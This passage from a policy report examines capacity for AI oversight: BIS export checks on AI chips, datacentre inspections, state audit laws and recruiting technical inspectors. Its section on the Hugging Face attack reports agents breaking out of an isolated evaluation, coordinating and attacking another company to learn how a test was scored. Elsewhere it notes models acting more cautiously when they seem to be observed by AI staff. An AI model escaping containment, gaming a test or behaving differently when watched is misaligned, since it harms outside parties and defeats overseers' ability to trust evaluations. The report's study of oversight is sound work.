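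The officer then needs the agreement of the buyer and often of the host government. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visit and its officials attend. A government could once block a check by never agreeing on a date. In October 2022 BIS announced that after 60 days of delay it would start adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which requires exporters to get a signed statement from the buyer and bars them from using licence exemptions. After another 60 days it would start moving the buyer to the Entity List, which requires licences that BIS has rarely granted since 2025. BIS put 63 parties on the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China that had not scheduled a check in time. The policy can punish a company for its government's delay, but it also gives the company a strong reason to press officials to allow the check.

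During the visit, the officer asks the buyer what the goods are used for, inspects them and compares them with the export papers. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald's procedure would add a check of a random sample of serial numbers and a test of whether the machines work. The officer then reports that the goods were there, that something was wrong, or that the visit was inconclusive.

After a bad or inconclusive report, BIS can refuse licences, list the buyer or open a criminal investigation. The sponsors of a House bill, reposted on Congress.wiki, warn that BIS may list people by mistake. The State Department runs a similar programme for weapons, and fewer than a third of the cases it closed under that programme in the 2025 fiscal year ended unfavourably, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

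A visit is usually one piece of evidence among several. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (*Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, 2025) that investigators build cases from paperwork, end-use checks and knowledge of how chips move through the supply chain. Prosecutors value the servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme, which ran through companies in South-East Asia, at $2.5 billion. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers, which an officer who only counted boxes would have counted as real.

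### Officers, regions and workload

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about 11 officers abroad in September 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). By June 2025 it had 12, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, New Delhi, Singapore, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). A year later the head of BIS, Kessler, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that it had 25, and asked for money to raise the number to 65.

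Each officer covers a large area. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, written before the expansion, criticised having one officer cover all of South-East Asia and Australia. Kessler did not list where the new officers went. In November 2026 the government named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher risk of diversion. Of these, only Singapore had a resident officer in 2025.

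Agents based in the United States travel to some of the places without an export-control officer, but each field agent already has about 23 cases, compared with six to ten for similar agents at the FBI.

Officers made roughly 1,620 checks in the 2025 fiscal year, about 88% of the total. If there were 12 of them, each made about 135 checks, more than one every two working days. The IAEA carries out about 11 visits a year per inspector, though it sends teams and many of its sites are far more complicated. At the American pace, an officer can confirm that a machine is in a building but has no time to audit what happens there.

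For the 2026 fiscal year, the agency asked for $19.5 million for overseas enforcement and wanted 30 officers, which is about $650,000 each if the money covered nothing else. It got 25 of them. Its enforcement unit wanted to grow from 247 posts to 473 but ended up with 299, so the agency seems to have prioritised the overseas posts. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration wants 669 enforcement posts and wants to raise the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, but Congress decides the final sum.

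BIS therefore needed about a year to add 13 officers. It probably sent experienced agents, because a newcomer would have had little time to learn export law. The agency does not appear to publish how it trains officers or which languages they must speak. An officer in Singapore who covered the whole region would have dealt with speakers of Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay, and surely needed interpreters. The agency's budget lets it employ foreign citizens abroad under contract, some of whom could interpret.

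Staff of the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, do some of the checks. When GAO reviewed controls on firearms exports, it found that BIS had given these staff no guidance and so could not be sure they were qualified or impartial. Impartiality is a concern because their agency's main job is to help American companies sell abroad. In a separate review of export controls, GAO (2025) advised the department to improve its workforce planning.

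### How many servers a team can count in a day

No agency appears to publish how fast its officers count servers, so this example combines published figures with a guess at how long it takes to count each one.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any datacentre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at the full capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A typical H100 server holds eight chips, so the limit is about 94 servers.

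Suppose four people work in two pairs. In each pair, one person reads and photographs the serial number while the other finds it on the operator's list. If the team spends five hours among the racks, the middle of the four to six hours that IAEA inspectors spend inside a plant, the two pairs have 600 minutes between them. Reading a label might take two minutes per server. Confirming that the server also runs and contains the right chips might take ten.

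| Task | Labels only (2 minutes) | Labels and working chips (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Servers checked in one day | 300 | 60 |
| 94 servers (the new rule's limit) | About 1.5 hours | About 1.5 days |
| Random sample of 300 servers | 1 day | 5 days |
| 12,500 servers (100,000 chips) | 42 days | 208 days |

A site with 100,000 chips was among the largest under construction in early 2025, according to the Institute for Progress (2025). Counting every chip is not worth the time, since a team could check a random sample of 300 in one to five days and would probably detect a 1% shortfall.

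Chips spread across many small sites may take officers longer to check than the same number at a few large ones. The Institute for Progress calculated that a smuggler could have used a planned licensing exemption for orders of up to 1,700 chips to buy 100,000 through 60 shell companies. Each order would fill only about 210 servers, which a team could check in less than a day at the faster rate, but the team would have to arrange visits to 60 addresses. The November rule abolished the exemption, which BIS had never put into practice, but smugglers can still split up their orders.

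### Proposals for trial inspections

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the clearest plan for getting from ordinary checks to inspections of the largest datacentres. He proposes an International AI Agency that would develop in five phases:

1. National AI institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes build ways to share data, methods and joint tests.
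3. Governments agree on common standards at AI summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies follow the standards, first by comparing their publications with independent findings and then by trying out remote monitoring of chips.
5. Auditors make trial visits to frontier datacentres.

On these visits, auditors would only examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features inside them. Belfield also suggests a registry of advanced chips, which could start with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Auditors would then make random checks of the registry, from chip factories to datacentres.

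Belfield puts the visits last because governments find them hard to accept. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree its model text on inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield built his domestic plan on American duties to report large datacentres and training runs, but in 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that imposed them. The chips his auditors would examine also lack most of the monitoring features he has in mind.

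Congress may supply one of those features. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would direct BIS to require location tracking in exported advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). If the tracking worked, officers would know which buildings to visit. In 2025 Dunlap doubted that companies were ready and expected many false alarms, each of which BIS would have to investigate.

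No government appears to have run a trial inspection of the kind Belfield describes. The United States came close to a standing arrangement for inspections in 2024, when BIS created an authorisation to let approved foreign datacentres import chips without a licence for each order if their owners accepted on-site reviews by American officials. The November 2026 rule removed that authorisation, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

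The records available for a trial are improving. American companies that receive chips without a licence in the five higher-risk countries must now report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The United States' chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates include reporting requirements for selected buyers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that datacentres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysian officials could check those declarations against the machines at a few willing operators without a treaty or new hardware.

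A trial visit now would replace the guesses in the worked example with measured times. It would also show operators what a visit exposes, and exposure is one of their main reasons to resist. It couldn't test monitoring features that don't exist yet, though, which is a reason to follow Belfield's order.

### Protecting trade secrets during a visit

A visitor to a datacentre can learn who the customers are, how many chips each one rents, and how the operator has arranged its network and cooling. Some of this information would be valuable to competitors. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He therefore suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and look at only a few racks.

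Remote checks could reduce what visitors need to see. In a proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve it in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for site visits that a datacentre could adopt. During some inspections, a site may cover sensitive equipment and displays, log off its computers and remove papers. It can also limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. A datacentre operator could replace customers' names with code numbers, as long as each customer had the same code in every record so that the totals still added up. Inspectors could photograph only serial labels, and the operator could check the pictures for anything else before the inspectors left.

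These protections can keep inspectors and prosecutors from getting evidence they need. Operators might especially want to cover network cabling, but an engineer needs to see it to judge whether a hall is suitable for large training runs. Prosecutors may also need photographs that the operator wants to delete. The two sides would have to agree before the visit which items stay visible, and keep a sealed copy of anything they dispute.

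An Asian cloud company may also fear that an American officer will pass its customer list to American competitors or to an intelligence agency, as happened with information from the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq. Host-country officials could hold the full records and give the visiting officer only the discrepancies, but this works only if their government wants to find them.

### Does the job need AI researchers?

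Specialised engineers make up only 9% of the staff BIS has requested for 2027. The request covers 290 more agents, 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, 40 officers abroad and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The engineers decide whether an item needs a licence, testify in court and help agents explain to judges why a technology is dangerous. In 2025 the agency had 33 such technical staff for about 150 criminal investigators, or roughly one for every five, and it planned to hire more, including chemists and biologists as well as engineers.

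Datacentre technicians, customs officers and accountants are better prepared than AI researchers to find out where AI chips are. Operators also risk less by letting them in, since someone who has never trained a model can learn little from a glimpse of a training log.

The November 2026 rule makes the argument harder, because the rule depends on who uses the chips. Exporters must now keep records of how a foreign datacentre checks its customers and who owns them, and chips already installed there can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An auditor can check most of this. But the rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of restricted companies, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. If an operator claims that a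 Chinese customer's 2,000 chips run a recommender, somebody has to judge from the logs whether that is true, which an auditor can't do. Wrongly accepting the claim would allow the kind of use the rule is meant to stop.

Machine-learning engineers don't have to make the visits. Officers could collect the logs and send them to a few engineers in Washington, who would serve every region. At the agency's ratio of one technical specialist to five officers, 65 officers would need about 13 specialists, and perhaps only half of them would have to know machine learning. A law on training runs would require a larger share of specialists with that knowledge, because officers would need to know at every visit what the chips were computing.

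The weakness of this division of work is that the engineers can judge only what the officers bring back. An officer who doesn't know which log matters may leave without it, and the operator may change or delete it before a second visit. A written list of records to copy would help until operators changed their software. BIS could find out how often officers miss important records by sending a machine-learning engineer on a few dozen of its ordinary checks.

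## Private auditors and evaluators embedded in AI companies

A state with too few engineers can leave much of the inspection to private auditors or non-profit evaluators, while the state decides who qualifies, what the audit must cover and what happens after a bad report. Listed companies already have their accounts checked this way. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws that apply this approach to AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

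### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois has gone further than any other state in requiring audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar safety laws without this requirement.

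Governor Gavin Newsom signed two Californian laws on 9 September. Under SB 813, a state agency must decide what an auditor has to show to call itself an independent verification organisation. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. The table draws on the Illinois act and on the Californian texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Illinois audits | California's verification organisations | California's registry |
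|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | In force from 1 January 2029 |
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No | No, but only registered auditors may check compliance with state law |
| Competence | Experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety | Staff with enough technical expertise, as the agency defines it | A team that has the necessary skills between its members |
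| Independence | No financial interest in either direction; fee cannot depend on the result | Same rule on fees; no operational dependence on the company | No auditing of one's own work; no job talks with the company during the audit; 12 months' gap after working there on the subject |
| What the state receives | A redacted audit report | A yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding | Registration details and complaints |

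The competence rules are loose. An accounting firm could meet the Illinois test by contracting a few specialists, and California will register an auditor without examining it. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy California's independence rules. These rules should increase the number of auditors, because many accountants know how to test a company's internal controls. But the specialists they subcontract will come from the same small group that other employers want to hire.

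An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and put competent people in charge. The audit does not have to include testing a model or counting chips, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The auditor may see all the material reasonably needed, but the developer can ban copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on site. The state gets only the redacted report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, which the developer keeps.

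SB 813 is weaker still. The office of its author, Senator McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. The June draft would have set up a state commission on AI safety standards (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 813*, 2026), but the final text has no commission. Instead, the agency will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The main incentive for developers is that an audit following the agency's standards counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if somebody sues over harm.

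The legislature also softened AB 1405. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars this only during the audit. By comparison, senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they examined.

Even a registry could cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the agency's estimate for an earlier version of the bill, reported in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is between half and all of the federal AI centre's budget.

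*State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, an update from the legislative tracker MultiState, calculated that the 2028 start gave the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the Illinois law needs. The IAEA takes at least that long to turn an applicant into an inspector who can do routine work, even with an established course and experienced colleagues to teach it.

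### What California's expert group recommended

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites cases in which AI agents had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The order led him to name a group of four outside experts, including Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The proposals before the group included requiring companies to admit embedded evaluators who would verify safety frameworks and assess the companies' own tests, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

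*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" and independent testing through training, development and deployment. The announcement doesn't specify whether evaluators would work inside the company or work elsewhere and run repeated tests under contract.

The report proposes that licensed organisations turn California's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Illinois officials have no right to unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise.

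California wants the power to limit AI systems that design their successors. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes this as a cap on the compute a company can use to have AI do AI research. Enforcing such a cap would require compute accounting, so an organisation that specialises in testing models would need to hire people who can read cluster logs.

None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He does not mention evaluators in the statement CalMatters quotes.

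### Pledges by the companies and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September that called for slower AI development. He offered them as a way to verify that a company had really slowed down. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the terms Anthropic offered. Evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

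Evaluators with access like a risk team's could read test results and incident reports. To confirm a slowdown, they would also need to know which training runs the company had planned and what its chips were doing, and a risk team may not see all of that. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

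Neither company appears to have said publicly how many evaluators it has admitted since. In September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complicated cases.

The federal government has left the choice of auditors to the companies. The six that signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) each promised to hire an external auditor. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official explaining the administration's thinking before the signing. The official said that the companies have the most expertise in AI, that "these people are not 12-year-olds," and that they can slow their own models if they consider the situation so dire.

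The official is right about the expertise, since the EU's AI Office and CAISI both have trouble hiring the kind of engineers that developers employ by the hundred. But an expert who works for the company also has a stake in the release date. Conflicts of interest like this are why other industries where companies know more than anyone else have outside audits. Competition makes it harder for one company to slow down alone, and the same official complained that the leading companies had not agreed on anything.

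### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The best-known test of outside investigators came in summer 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published an investigation on 26 August. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave, and OpenAI each published a report the same day.

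The outside work took at most 37 days if it began after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Reading all the messages and files once, at two minutes each, would take about 2,300 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for a team of 12.

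AI presumably did much of the reading in METR's investigation. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The same amount would pay a top-level researcher at the British AI Security Institute for about two years. The model METR used came from the same family as the agents it was investigating.

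This arrangement made METR depend on the company under investigation for its main tool, and a model may overlook behaviour in related models' logs that it would produce itself. METR could have used a competitor's model, but then OpenAI's internal logs would have passed through the competitor's servers. A large open-weight model on government computers would avoid these problems, although it might be worse at reading the logs than the best commercial models.

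METR also described its own investigation as brief. OpenAI had consented to it, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The investigation's speed is therefore weak evidence of how well outsiders could investigate a developer that wanted to hide an incident.

### How many people do this work

Nobody seems to have counted the independent evaluators. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards in the field, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. That number is a poor estimate of how many evaluators there are, because some signatories do other work and many evaluators presumably didn't sign.

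If about a dozen groups outside government test frontier models, and each has 10 to 40 technical staff, they employ 120 to 480 such people in total. The number of groups and the staff per group are both guesses. The number of people who could run an investigation like METR's is surely smaller. Placing ten embedded evaluators at each of five developers would take 50 people, or between about a tenth and two-fifths of the total.

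Ten may be too few. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, say an evaluation may need experts in fields including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. They also want auditors to examine the incentives inside the company.

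Consultancies could supply some of these auditors and evaluators. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and neglect issues like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Bringing in more firms may therefore not add evaluators who know how to look for dangers.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

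The common objection to private audits is that the company picks and pays the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Californian legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could shop around for the credit rating they wanted, and Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists fears the same pattern in AI.

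METR says it doesn't take funding from frontier developers, yet one of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with those companies. Banning payment would not be enough to remove this pressure, because evaluators would still depend on the companies for access.

A remedy therefore has to deal with both access and money. Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia propose a federal clearinghouse in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). It would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Developers could no longer choose their auditors, and an auditor who wrote a harsh report could still get the next assignment. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding. California's report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators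 itself.

The clearinghouse's weak point is its opt-in fee scheme. A developer with something to hide could stay out unless a law like Illinois's required the audit and accepted only auditors the clearinghouse had assigned. The fund would also have to cover computing costs, or the company under investigation would again cover them, as it did with the earlier $400,000.

Personal ties are harder to remove. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR. Critics also object that some evaluators belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. Some White House officials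 and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the companies.

The researchers reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have built frontier models are well suited to judging them. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague or a spouse at a developer would leave few experienced evaluators. AB 1405's 12-month gap is more workable, and the bill's ban on relationships likely to impair an auditor's objectivity could cover a spouse. The September letter adds that evaluators should disclose their conflicts and keep editorial control, and that companies should give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If several groups examined the same model, a friendly report from one would stand out.

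Chiodo describes embedded auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for cultural capture. Bank examiners who work inside banks raise the same worry. The problem is hard to avoid because, as Chiodo also argues, evaluators need access to people, which means spending time with them. Rotating evaluators and having a second team outside the building would help more than keeping evaluators away.

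Both critics also distrust Anthropic's right to redact. Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. An evaluator could file the full report with a regulator, as California proposes, so that an official can check whether a redacted passage really concerned security.

Models may also behave better than usual for evaluators inside the company. In August the non-profit Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. The average effects were small, but the models answered more cautiously when users appeared to be AI company employees. An embedded evaluator using a staff account could appear to be one too. Chiodo wants to sample the model's behaviour when it has no sign that anybody is testing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, responds that random samples don't help to anticipate new problems, and says the field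 does not know how to solve this one.

Legal duties might make audits more serious or more mechanical. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements would prevent companies from staging tests for show. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Illinois's requirement to check developers against their own frameworks seems especially vulnerable to this problem.

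### What the state still needs to know

California's earlier safety law, SB 53, relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to manage their risks and disclose evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. This description comes from *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI and other institutions. Private auditors can do much of this verification, but someone in government has to judge the auditors.

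That work starts with deciding which applicants to admit. SB 813 requires applicants to submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and an official who has never tested a model cannot tell whether these are good or only look impressive. The agency therefore needs at least a few experienced evaluators before the first applications arrive, which could be in 2028, or sooner now that the governor has ordered the agency to move faster.

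Officials need expertise to assess the auditors' reports. AB 1405 requires auditors to list gaps in the evidence or access they had, but an official has to know which gaps matter. The EU's AI Office has to decide the same thing when it reads developers' replies. Judging a redaction takes a security specialist, who can tell whether the hidden text would reveal a real vulnerability or only embarrass the developer, and a lawyer who can dispute the redaction. In Illinois the reports go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and neither has an obvious reason to employ machine-learning engineers.

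Reading an audit report is not enough to catch an auditor who did poor work and described it well. Congress responded to this problem in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, by creating a board whose inspectors check audit firms' files. An AI regulator could repeat part of one or two audits a year, on a sample it chose itself. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a small team could do this, but its members would need the skills to do the original audit.

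State officials would have to judge evidence most quickly in an emergency. Under California's proposal, they could order an immediate shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a court would review the order afterwards. An evaluator inside the company might supply the evidence, and the developer's engineers would probably dispute it within hours. An official who had to hire a consultant to find out who was right would lose most of the time the shutdown power was meant to save.

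## Competing with AI companies for the same people

Officials who must judge a developer's evidence, or notice what an auditor has left out, need skills that AI companies pay far more for than governments do. This pay gap matters most when hiring engineers who have worked on very large training runs. For many other inspectorate jobs, governments may lose as many candidates to slow hiring and legal restrictions as to low pay.

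### The pay gap

The median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000 a year, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. The figure comes from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, including shares and bonuses. It is a rough guide, because the people who report may not be typical and the figure doesn't separate researchers and security staff from other engineers.

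The table compares public pay with $500,000, using the exchange rate from October 2026.

| Post | Yearly pay | $500,000 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Highest US executive rate (2025) | $250,600 | 2.0 |
| AI innovation director, UK Cabinet Office (maximum) | £163,000 (about $219,000) | 2.3 |
| Top of the general US federal scale (2025) | $195,200 | 2.6 |
| Top technical level at AISI | £145,000 (about $195,000) | 2.6 |
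| EU AI Office, recent notices (maximum) | $120,000 | 4.2 |
| New IAEA inspector, grade P3 | About $102,000 | 4.9 |

Most of the public salaries are maximums, but the company figure is a median, so the pay gap for an ordinary official is wider than the table shows. The gap is smaller after tax for EU and IAEA staff, who pay little or no income tax.

The British government can pay more than AISI's ceiling when it wants to. The Cabinet Office is offering up to £163,000 for a director to promote and track the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). That is £18,000 more than AISI's best-paid technical staff can earn.

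Pay at the top of the industry is far higher. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI, says leading researchers at frontier developers can earn seven or even eight figures a year. A single $10 million package would use up CAISI's annual budget.

### New doctorates and departures from government

Nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), an opinion article that gives no source for the figure. American agencies also lose candidates to citizenship rules. Non-citizens earned 59% of AI-related doctorates from American universities in 2022, according to a White House report cited by the Institute for Law & AI.

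Of every 100 new AI doctorates, about 41 go to American citizens. If those citizens choose industry as often as other graduates do, only about 12 of them take jobs outside it, and universities, national laboratories and every government agency compete for those 12. An inspectorate that required both a new AI doctorate and American citizenship would be choosing from very few people.

Most evidence on people moving between governments and AI companies consists of individual named cases, because no AI institute appears to publish how many technical staff leave or where they go.

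American agencies have published a little more about staff losses. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in a 2024 recruitment drive. Some have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid leave before resignation, which was intended to shrink the federal workforce. A research group at the tax authority, the IRS, reported losing 63 people in 2025 who had worked on AI full or part time, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. Company salaries alone cannot explain these losses, since the government was encouraging its staff to leave.

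### Can governments hire these people?

Governments can hire technical people. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that brings technologists into agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for cohorts of 1,000. NobleReach, a non-profit that places technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first cohort, then 1,300 and 3,000 applicants for later cohorts. AISI has hired over 100 technical staff while paying well below industry salaries.

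The figures show that a government could fill most technical posts in an inspectorate, but they are weak evidence that it could hire the few engineers who can judge a very large training run. Expressing interest takes almost no effort, NobleReach mainly recruits young people, and neither organisation says how many applicants had worked on a frontier model.

Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, another recruiter for government, says experienced technologists weigh mission and working environment as well as pay. She says about 11,000 technologists have expressed interest through her organisation. She judges an agency by whether it could hire an interested candidate within two months. The NRC takes 148 days on average, more than twice as long.

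A sense of mission helps governments recruit, but it is a weaker advantage over AI companies than over most employers. Mahmood observes that many leading researchers already choose a company for its ideology or sense of purpose, and someone worried about AI risk can take a well-paid job on a developer's safety team. A government has to offer something a company can't. At AISI, evaluators see unreleased models from several competing developers, and their findings go to ministers. CAISI can offer similar access, but it can no longer offer the chance to publish.

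The choice of agency also affects recruitment. According to the surge report, several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security, because of its bureaucratic reputation and objections to its work. An AI inspectorate in an unpopular ministry might have to pay more to hire the same people.

Retention is harder to judge than recruitment, and the Tech Force plans for people to leave after a year or two. Such short appointments suit advisers better than inspectors. An IAEA recruit trains for roughly 9 to 18 months before working alone on routine inspections. With similar training, someone on a two-year appointment would work independently for 6 to 15 months, and someone on a one-year appointment for three months at most.

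### Which posts need frontier experience

The surge report sorts AI security experts into eight types, and its appendix adds a ninth, security engineering. The table's entries for uses in an inspectorate and need for experience are estimates.

| Type of expert | Use in an inspectorate | Experience of very large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Judging whether the declared code would produce the declared model | Usually needed |
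| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Reading cluster logs and estimating plausible speeds | Needed for the hardest cases |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Testing models and trying to get past their safeguards | Useful |
| Multi-agent safety | Reconstructing how a group of agents behaved | Useful |
| Adversarial defence | Looking for hidden behaviour planted in a model | Useful |
| Security engineering | Checking who can reach the weights | Not needed |
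| Application security | Checking filters and limits on users | Not needed |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing training data and finding altered records | Rarely needed |
| Systems safety and governance | Comparing a company's controls with a standard | Not needed |

Only the first two types depend heavily on people who have run large training jobs. The typology also leaves out most of the people an inspectorate needs, including lawyers, interviewers, accountants and datacentre technicians, because it was written for emergencies.

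The AI Security Institute advertises for a similar mix. In October 2026, its job board included a senior software engineer to work on chemical and biological risks and an engineering lead to work on how AI influences people. A good engineer from a bank or a games company could probably do either job.

Officials consulted for the surge report said that people who are expert in both AI and another relevant field, such as biology or cyber-attacks, are exceedingly rare. They also said that specialists who don't share a technical language take longer to develop one than a crisis lasts. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by permanently pairing AI specialists with experts in other fields well before an emergency.

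### What a team of 100 would cost

The table compares what an inspectorate would spend on 100 staff at different salaries with the budgets of CAISSI ($10 million) and AISI (£66 million, or about $89 million). The staff costs assume that pensions, insurance and other employment costs add 30% to pay, and they exclude computing, travel and offices.

| Pay | Yearly staff cost | Compared with CAISSI's budget | Share of AISI's budget |
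|---|---|---|---|
| All at $148,000 (middle of AISI's level 5) | $19 million | 1.9 times | 22% |
| All at $195,200 (top of the US general scale) | $25 million | 2.5 times | 29% |
| All at $250,600 (top US executive rate) | $33 million | 3.3 times | 37% |
| All at $500,000 | $65 million | 6.5 times | 73% |
| Mixed team | $26 million | 2.6 times | 30% |

The mixed team has 15 frontier engineers at $500,000, 35 other technical specialists at $195,200, and 50 lawyers, investigators and technicians at $120,000. It would cost only about $1 million a year more than a team of 100 people all paid at the top of the general scale. If the 15 engineers were paid $1 million each, the total annual cost would rise to about $36 million.

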